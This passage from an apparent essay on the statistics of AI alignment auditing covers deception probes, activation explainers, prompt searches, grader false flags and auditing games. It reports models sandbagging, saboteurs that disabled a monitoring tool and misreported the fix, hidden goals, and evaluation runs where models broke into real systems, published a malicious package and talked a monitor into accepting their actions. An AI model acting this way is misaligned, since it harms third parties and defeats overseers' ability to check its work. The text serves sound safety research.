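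More varied training data can therefore help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that existing probes missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, while a probe trained on every kind of lie in the study did well on all of them. But training such a probe requires examples of the kind of lie the auditor is looking for, which the auditor may not have. Specialised probes are not a dependable alternative. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given type of deception ranked among the top three for that type in only 8 of 16 cases.

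*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results on eight models with hidden goals. A probe separated false denials of the goal from honest answers with a median AUROC of 0.91. In one model, though, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 when the denials were lies and still had 0.745 when the model had no hidden goal and its denials were true. The probe was therefore partly detecting something other than lying, perhaps the topic. An auditor should test a detector on the kind of lie they suspect and on honest answers to the same questions.

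### What an intervention adds

Removing a feature during computation, called ablation, shows whether a behaviour depends on it. Amplifying the feature shows whether it can produce the behaviour. A feature that detects a behaviour well may not pass either test. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it.

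Interventions need controls, because a strong push in almost any direction can change a model's answer. When Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features, one of them cut the model's score on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is poor evidence that the feature carries out reasoning, since other kinds of damage would also lower the score. In their secret-key experiment, Lim and colleagues compared suppressing different pairs of features. Suppressing the two most connected features made the model reveal the key in every case where it had been hiding it, while suppressing other pairs from their ten main features did so 46% of the time on average. The difference between 100% and 46% is better evidence that the two features have a special role than the 100% alone.

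A specific causal effect still doesn't establish intent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they steered its activations from "reward" towards "penalty", it gave odd numbers much more often. They interpret this as evidence that the model had a belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that the altered state could instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, because steering any of these would have the same effect. A feature's label can even suggest the wrong direction of effect. Amplifying a feature labelled as risky code made Claude Mythos Preview more cautious.

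Situations where the explanations predict different behavior are more informative. Suppose a model leaves a bug out of its report, and the auditor suspects that it wants approval. A model that wants approval should mention the bug when nobody will judge the work, and find another way to hide it when the report has a compulsory section on bugs. A model with a fixed habit of omitting bugs would still omit it in the first case and probably fail to hide it in the second. If the flagged feature's activity follows these changes, and suppressing the feature stops the concealment in whatever form it takes, the case for intent is much stronger.

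### Natural language autoencoders as a second method

Natural language autoencoders, which pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor, are a convenient second method because they need no feature dictionary and the auditor doesn't have to suggest an answer. To train theirs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor separately on these descriptions, after which the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance.

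The second stage was reinforcement learning. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions. The reconstructor turns each description z into an estimate ĥ(z), and the description earns, in its basic form,

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the writing close to its original style.

Because this reward doesn't depend on truth, the researchers validated the descriptions separately. They tested how well a reader could use them to recover facts with known answers, and found that this improved with training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a hidden code. The researchers also checked particular findings with other methods. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported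 the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. An auditor who only searched the descriptions for "deception" would have reported a hit, but they referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. A method that traces how features influence an output showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied more on that result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

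Confabulation is a serious problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check descriptions from four released autoencoders against the source texts. For each autoencoder, the language model judged more than 75% of the claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text named a man Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description called him both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Yet the descriptions could be used to classify the texts by features such as topic and sentiment with 79–86% accuracy. An unsupported claim could also reflect something that the model being described represented but the text never mentioned, so the 75% figure is not quite an error rate for claims about that model. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own, confabulation increased as reconstruction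 improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly constant.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) helps explain why training doesn't remove false claims. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and reconstruction became detectably worse for only about 2% of them. The test misses many real effects. When a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28% of the time, but adjusting for that rate would still raise the 2% to only about 7%. In small artificial settings, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording that a separately trained one mostly could not use. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for any single sentence in a description.

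Even a true description may give an auditor no new information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could infer from the original text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a clearer benefit in Qwen3-8B, which was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from the descriptions than from the essay. They had less success determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design helped. They cite earlier work in which autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor can check whether a description adds anything by giving only the transcript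 to another language model and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones in a short final stage of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### When two tools make the same mistakes

Suppose a probe flags 50% of lies and 5% of honest answers, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. An autoencoder's descriptions mention deception at the same rates. If both tools flag an answer, it is tempting to multiply the ratios and get 100. The correct calculation is

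combined ratio = 10 × P(second flags, given a lie the first flagged) / P(second flags, given an honest answer the first flagged)

The two probabilities are 50% and 5% only if the tools' results are independent both among lies and among honest answers. The table shows what happens otherwise, assuming a 1% prior probability that the answer is a lie.

| Overlap between the tools | Second flags a lie the first flagged | Second flags an honest answer the first flagged | Combined ratio | Probability of a lie |
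|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 50% | 5% | 100 | 50% |
| Moderate | 60% | 20% | 30 | 23% |
| Heavy | 80% | 60% | 13 | 12% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 10 | 9% |

Tools that read the same activations are likely to give overlapping evidence. An honest answer about a fraud trial may activate the probe, and a verbalizer that reads the same activation may well mention fraud. Repeated hits from one tool also overlap, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so ten mentions of deception are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

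Accuracy figures don't show how much the tools' mistakes overlap. In *Telling FIBS*, the probe's median AUROC was 0.91, the models' self-reports also reached 0.91, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.94. All three scored the same answers, and they could have reached these figures whether they shared most of their mistakes or very few. An auditor can measure the overlap by running both tools on the same honest transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts and a 5% false-alarm rate for each tool, independent tools would both flag two or three transcripts. If they both flag 30, the overlap among honest answers is as large as in the third row.

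The second tool's failure to flag the answer also counts as evidence. If the tools are independent, it lowers the combined ratio from 10 to about 5. An auditor who tries five tools and reports only the one that agrees is searching again, this time among tools.

Evidence from outside the activations is less likely to share the errors of methods that read them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker, often before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. These examples existed independently of the autoencoder's descriptions, so confabulation by its verbalizer cannot explain them.

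## Searches over prompts and transcripts

Auditors also search what a model writes. They may try thousands of prompts to see whether any produces a deceptive answer, or look through records of what the model has already done. A feature labelled "deception" is indirect evidence, because it can fire while the model is being honest. A deceptive answer is itself an example of deception, so the length of the search affects its weight as evidence differently.

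### What one reproducible failure proves

Suppose an auditor tries 100,000 prompts on the chatbot from the heater example. One prompt includes a warning against leaving the heater on overnight, and the chatbot still replies that leaving it on is safe. The auditor runs the same prompt 100 more times and gets the same answer 90 times. This proves the existence claim that the model can give this answer to this prompt. The 99,999 prompts that didn't produce the answer don't weaken the claim, because the repeat runs are new evidence about a single prompt.

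The repeat runs are necessary because a language model's output is partly random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that this probability is small but above zero for many prompts, including some that a model nearly always refuses. If all 100,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the search would produce one bad answer on average, and the prompt that produced it would be no more likely than the others to produce another.

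Calling the answer deceptive takes more evidence than calling it false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that deception requires a model to mislead someone while privately representing the truth. It criticises a study of models cheating at chess because the study's definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves. The heater auditor could ask the chatbot what the warning said, to check that it had understood, and then remove any instruction or incentive to reassure the user. If the false answer disappears when the instruction does, the auditor has shown that the model will mislead people when told to, which is much less worrying.

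### Estimating how often it happens

When an auditor optimises the prompts, the fraction that cause failures does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. An optimising search changes the wording of a prompt, keeps the versions that bring the model closest to failing, and builds the next versions from those. The prompt that causes a failure may be one that no user would type, or it may describe a common situation that the search was slow to reach. If the search finds one failure in 100,000 prompts, the rate in ordinary use could therefore be far below 0.001% or far above it.

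A high failure rate under pressure is just as hard to interpret. In 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic simulated the situation and had an automated auditor try to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that it does not know how often the conditions behind these actions, such as an impossible task, arise in real use. The gap between 82% and about 30% is better evidence than any single rate, since all three models faced the same kind of pressure.

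If an auditor reports only that a long search found a failure, that is also weak evidence about what the model is generally like. Suppose one model fails on 1 in 100 of the prompts that a search generates, and another fails on 1 in 10,000. A search of 100,000 prompts will almost certainly find at least one failure in either model, so finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The number of failures would easily distinguish the models, with about 1,000 for the first and 10 for the second, and an auditor who keeps a full log of the search can report it.

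To estimate a rate in ordinary use, the auditor needs a random sample of ordinary conversations. If a sample of 100,000 contained one failure, the best estimate would be 1 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. If a sample of n contains no failures, the formula that bounded the false-alarm rate after clean tests on harmless models, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also bounds the failure rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for medical trials. For large n it simplifies to

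upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Random conversations with no failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the real one, which is a reason to read 3/n as a limit and never as an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In an audit, if the grader catches only a share s of real failures, the bound rises to about 3/(sn), so a grader that misses half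 of them doubles every rate in the table.

Jones and colleagues developed a way to get more out of a small sample. An auditor who records only whether each query failed learns very little from 1,000 clean results. They instead measured each query's elicitation probability, and found that the highest probability p to expect among n queries follows a regular pattern:

−log(−log p) ≈ A + B log n

They fitted A and B to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extended the line to larger n. In tests with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, they used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a similar approach,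 which used 30% of a pool of 7,725 queries to predict risks in the other 70%.

These results are useful, but both methods assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues used a language model to write queries meant to elicit dangerous information, so their forecasts apply to attackers who use similar queries. Neither method can estimate a rate for ordinary users from the output of an optimising search.

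### False flags from the grader

Nobody can read a million transcripts, so auditors usually have another language model grade them, which can add false hits. Suppose 1 transcript in a million contains a real case of deception, and the grader always catches it but also wrongly flags 1 harmless transcript in 1,000. A million transcripts will produce one true flag and about 1,000 false ones. A flag therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of being correct, even though the grader correctly passes 99.9% of harmless transcripts.

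Staged review deals with this by applying slower, more careful checks to fewer and fewer transcripts. The table shows how this works for 100 million transcripts, 100 of which contain real deception. Each automated stage catches 90% of the real cases that reach it. The first stage wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, and the second wrongly keeps 1% of those.

| | Real cases left | False flags left | Chance that a flag is correct |
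|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | – | – |
| After a cheap first scan | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After a careful second scan | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

People can read the remaining 1,081 transcripts. Once they have confirmed a case, the number of transcripts the graders searched is no longer a reason to doubt it.

If the two scans make the same mistakes, as a probe and a verbalizer may, far more than 1,000 false flags will remain. Missed cases are a more serious problem, because cases discarded at one stage never reach later ones. The first scan should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, even though this leaves the second with more to check.

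Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts is a weak check. If staff read 3,000 and find nothing, up to about 1 in 1,000 of the discarded transcripts could still be real cases, or almost 100,000 in this example. It is better to hide known cases among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds. OpenAI had a natural version of this check when it monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, none triggered the most severe kind, and the monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately. That result is reassuring mainly about misconduct that employees can notice.

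A review at Anthropic shows how the choice of which transcripts to read affects the conclusion. For eleven months, the company's filters against biological weapons misuse did not run on its contractors' conversations with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model later checked the roughly 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to misuse it. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

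Setting most of the red-teaming transcripts aside was efficient, but Anthropic acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired a dangerous person as a red-teamer. The evidence about the transcripts set aside is the random sample, whose 30 clean transcripts are compatible with a rate of problematic transcripts of up to about 10%, or some 35 of the 378.

### Anthropic's scans for real break-ins

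The largest published search of this kind began in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs.

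In each incident, the exercise asked Claude to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application.

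The scan missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search for relevant runs, but the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The set included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Even a perfect grader would have missed this incident, because the transcript was not among those scanned. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the omission also made the problem look about three months newer than it was.

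Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed all of them. The search found the same four incidents, now spanning seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe.

If the second-stage reviewer had wrongly flagged even 1 transcript in 1,000, those seven runs would have been mixed in with about 9,200 false flags. The search recovered all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But four successes out of four show only that it catches more than about 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. Even that overstates the evidence, because Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, and they all came from tests built by the same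 outside partner.

A grader may also miss incidents because it accepts the excuses in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, also based on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic hid the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The second-stage reviewer in the large scan did catch this incident, so it was not misled in the same way.

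The overall rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million, would be misleading for almost any purpose because most of those transcripts gave Claude no chance to break into a real system. In the first scan, where Claude might at least have reached the internet, the rate was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate must be much higher among runs where Claude actually got online while attacking a target it couldn't reach. None of these figures describes ordinary users' conversations, where Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely. The clean result also covers only the kind of misconduct that the first stage could detect. A transcript in which the model lied to a user without going online would probably not have reached the second stage.

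No incidents were known before July, but only because nobody had looked. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed either. Readers can infer very little about the rate of failures from an absence of reports unless someone has been searching for failures.

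The scans showed what the models did, but not why. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after replaying altered transcripts and examining the models' internal activations, it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

### Anecdotes and rare, severe acts

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, relies too much on striking examples. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers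 had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues' main modern example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues accept that examples can illustrate a risk, but they want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions, and to compare it with a control.

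One of Anthropic's incidents shows how a single reassuring transcript can mislead. Anthropic noted in its July report that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack by itself once it identified the target as real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, the model backed down in only about 5.5% of the new continuations, so its original good behaviour had mostly been luck.

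The usual reply is that some acts are so harmful that a single case matters. Jones and colleagues write that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". A single case also refutes a claim that a model never does something, and many safety claims have that form. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a case has to be repeatable before anyone can tell what it means. For example, a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake. They also argue that high stakes don't justify a lower standard of evidence, which would encourage researchers to see what they fear.

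The reply is right about existence claims. Fifteen real systems installed the Mythos 5 package, and no control condition would change that. But we still need to know rates, even for the worst acts. The same alarming transcript could come from a model that does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations or from one that does so once in 10 billion. Over a billion conversations, the first model would produce about 100 disasters, while the second would have about a 90% chance of producing none.

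## Audits of models with planted faults

The false-alarm rate of a feature, a probe or a grader describes one step of an audit. To judge whether to trust an audit's conclusion, readers need the error rates of the whole process, which also depend on what the auditors chose to follow up and which results they believed. Multiplying the rates for each step doesn't give these figures, because errors in different steps are correlated.

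Researchers can measure how accurate the whole audit process is with an exercise usually called an auditing game. They train a fault into some models, leave others harmless, and ask auditors who don't know which is which to investigate. The share of faulty models that the auditors flag estimates the audit's sensitivity, and the share of harmless models they flag estimates its false-alarm rate. The harmless models serve as null models for the auditors' judgement as well as their tools.

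### A game with a hidden objective

Many later exercises build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that grades answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Teams of researchers then tried to discover the goal, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

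People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed it many times. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the goal. In one run, an agent suspected from internal evidence that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model. The developers had also used this game to improve the agents, so the success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

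These auditors knew the model had a hidden goal. They could misidentify that goal, but they had no harmless model to examine, so the game does not measure their false-alarm rate.

### The sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it can. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to say which were sandbagging. The red team trained its sandbagging models to show their full ability only when the input contained a hidden trigger, so that the organisers could prove these models were underperforming.

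After a trial game, the red team made the final one much harder. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many tests and Oak on only one. Two of the harmless models had distracting quirks. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. The third, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model, first after 160 person-hours and then after another 80 in which the team could also train the models.

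| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team could win only by giving every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%, so it probably exaggerated its confidence. If anything above 50% counts as a flag, the blue team flagged one of two sandbaggers and all three harmless models in the first phase. In the trial game, where the harmless models were unmodified, it flagged one of two sandbaggers and none of the three harmless models. Across both rounds, it flagged two of four sandbaggers and three of six harmless models, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

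Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. But between rounds, false alarms rose from none of three harmless models to all three when the red team chose ones that would look suspicious, so an audit's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless models it includes.

Several of the blue team's methods resembled searches with no fixed definition of a hit. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts found Baobab's 49.9% accuracy suspicious because it was so close to 50%. The blue team was also suspicious of Yew, even though Yew was Llama 3.1 8B underneath and the team had an openly identified copy of that model for comparison. The team had expected a larger model to be more capable.

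The team also tried many prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any produced a surprising improvement. Harmless models often improved as much as sandbaggers, and different models responded to different prompts. In the trial game, one prompt raised a sandbagger's score by 10 percentage points, which was statistically significant but did not consistently replicate.

Deception probes did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also fired on double negatives in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

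The most effective method was training each model on a single correct answer and measuring how much its score rose. Cedar improved sharply across several tests, which is why the blue team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but after the game it raised Oak's score by about 35 points on the test where Oak had been sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on one test, so even this method can implicate a harmless model.

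### Suspicious features in guilty and harmless models

The blue team did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, researchers who knew the answers examined Cedar and Oak with an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the features that fired most during the tests concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. Taylor and colleagues write that an auditor could treat these features as weak evidence of deliberate mistakes or concealed ability. The original Llama model's top features included fewer of this kind and more often concerned the task itself.

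The original model's most active feature on the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not explicitly refused anything. The feature wasn't among the top 20 in ordinary chat, so comparing the tests with everyday use would have made it look more suspicious. Taylor and colleagues warn that the blue team might have taken the feature as a sign of sandbagging.

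If an auditor counted any suspicious label among the top features as a hit, all three models would have had a hit. The number of such labels was more informative, but the blue team would have needed the original model to interpret it, and the rules did not allow access to that model.

Another feature, about acknowledging possible errors, seemed more active in Cedar while it was sandbagging, but only after the researchers shifted Cedar's feature values upwards to match the original model's typical level in ordinary chat. An auditor who could wait to see the results before deciding whether to make this adjustment would have had two chances to get a positive result. The feature's strength also tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly.

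### The overt saboteurs

Auditors did much better in an exercise at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. Two other versions were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, and one researcher had two hours to review the results. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

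A perfect score on five models is weak statistical evidence. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three show only that the sensitivity is above about 37%, and no false alarms out of two only that the false-alarm rate is below about 78%. The counts alone therefore don't rule out a likelihood ratio below 1.

The conversations are much better evidence. When asked to repair a tool that monitored AI systems for misconduct, one saboteur disabled the tool's checks and reported that it had fixed the tool. Another wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. In separate tests, an AI grader found no blatant sabotage by either harmless model.

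On its own, the automated agent would have identified only one saboteur. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but its overall summaries left them out and its average scores barely changed, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. An average over thousands of conversations can easily hide a few severe cases. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

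Released Claude models misbehaved less than any of the five models. Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would have been trivial to find if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the released ones. As it was, an auditor who compared the five with a released model would have had reason to suspect the harmless ones too.

### How much internal tools contributed

AuditBench is a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery or hidden political loyalty, and planted each in four ways. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses per audit, and the audit succeeded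 if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and three of these raised the success rate to 52–58%. The five internal tools helped with some models and hurt with others, and their average effect across the four kinds of model was about zero. One of them, which steered the model towards honesty, caused much of the harm by producing confessions to faults the models didn't have. The other four raised the success rate by about three percentage points on average.

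Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one success. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, giving the investigator their features raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. An improvement this large would arise by chance in about one in 130 comparisons. Because there were 56 models to choose from, the chance of at least one such improvement could be as high as about one in three. Coincidence is less likely because the features concerned AI governance and led the investigator to ask relevant questions. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

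An investigator can also fail to use good internal evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, features for competitive programming pointed towards the fault, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues note that feature lists are long and that an investigator must pick out the relevant entries without knowing what it is looking for.

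The next table compares the exercises and a study of harmful fine-tuning, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025).

| Exercise | What mainly produced the findings | Role of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, replayed by agents | Internal tools and a search of training data | Central |
| Sandbagging | Prompting for Oak, further training for Cedar | Probes pointed to Cedar, but the team did not rely on them |
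| Overt saboteurs | Reading conversations | None reported |
| AuditBench | Conversation, especially with varied prompts | Small on average, large in a few cases |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Training data and tests based on it | Not available |

Internal tools were central in only one of the three exercises that offered them. This is decent evidence that current auditors find more by talking to a model and examining its training data than by using internal tools, but it comes from a few planted faults. Many of those faults show up readily in conversation, which favours auditors who talk to the model.

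### A likelihood ratio from one study's counts

Egler and colleagues report enough audits of both harmful and harmless models to estimate a likelihood ratio. They studied fine-tuning services, which customers could abuse by training a company's model to give harmful answers. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could inspect the training data, question the model before and after training, and run safety tests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited each of eight harmful and five harmless models 20 times.

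With the best set of tools and a threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful cases. That is about 90 of 160 audits, against 1 of 100 for the harmless models:

likelihood ratio = (90/160) / (1/100) ≈ 56

A standard approximation for the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/90 − 1/160 + 1/1 − 1/100) ≈ 1.0

The 95% interval runs from 56 × e^(−1.96) to 56 × e^(1.96), or about 8 to 400. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the term 1/1, which reflects the single false alarm. A second false alarm at the same threshold would have halved the ratio.

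The interval is too narrow, partly because the researchers used the same audits to choose the best of nine sets of tools. When the auditor had the same tools except the ability to run Python code, it detected only 4.2% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Yet the two sets had the same AUROC, 0.811, and detected almost equal shares of harmful cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. The large gap at 1% therefore probably depends on the scores of a few harmless audits.

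Repeated audits of one model are also not independent. Suppose the auditor flags some harmless models nearly every time and others hardly ever. The five harmless models in this study must all be ones it hardly ever flags, but five is too small a sample to establish that the other kind is rare. At 95% confidence, up to 45% of harmless models could still be flagged nearly every time. The likelihood ratio for a new model could then be as low as 0.56/0.45, or about 1.2, even before allowing for the small number of harmful models.

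Egler and colleagues attribute some of the errors on the harmless models to real weaknesses that innocent fine-tuning had introduced by accident. If those weaknesses count as faults, the true false-alarm rate is lower.

### When auditors expect a fault

Eight of the 13 models in that study were harmful, so an auditor who knew this would start from a prior probability of 62%. The prior in an ordinary audit may be far lower. The table shows the probability that a flagged model is harmful.

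| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7% | 93% |
| 56 | 5% | 36% | 98.9% |
| 400 | 29% | 80% | 99.8% |

An audit that is nearly always right in an exercise can therefore be wrong about most of the models it flags in practice. A clean result also offers limited reassurance. This auditor missed 44% of harmful cases, so passing one audit would lower a 1% prior probability that a model is harmful only to about 0.4%.

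In AuditBench and the hidden-objective game, the prior was 100%, so auditors only had to decide which fault a model had.

Auditors who know that some models have planted faults may treat ambiguous evidence as incriminating, which would raise both their sensitivity and their false-alarm rate. Auditors who have examined many models without finding a fault may dismiss such evidence, which would lower both. Organisers could test whether expectations affect auditors' judgements by including some rounds in which no model has a fault, without telling the auditors how many faults to expect.

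### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training could be more diffuse. When an auditor wrote the opening words of an overt saboteur's answer, the completion sometimes included the model's goal. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this might work only because of how they trained the models.

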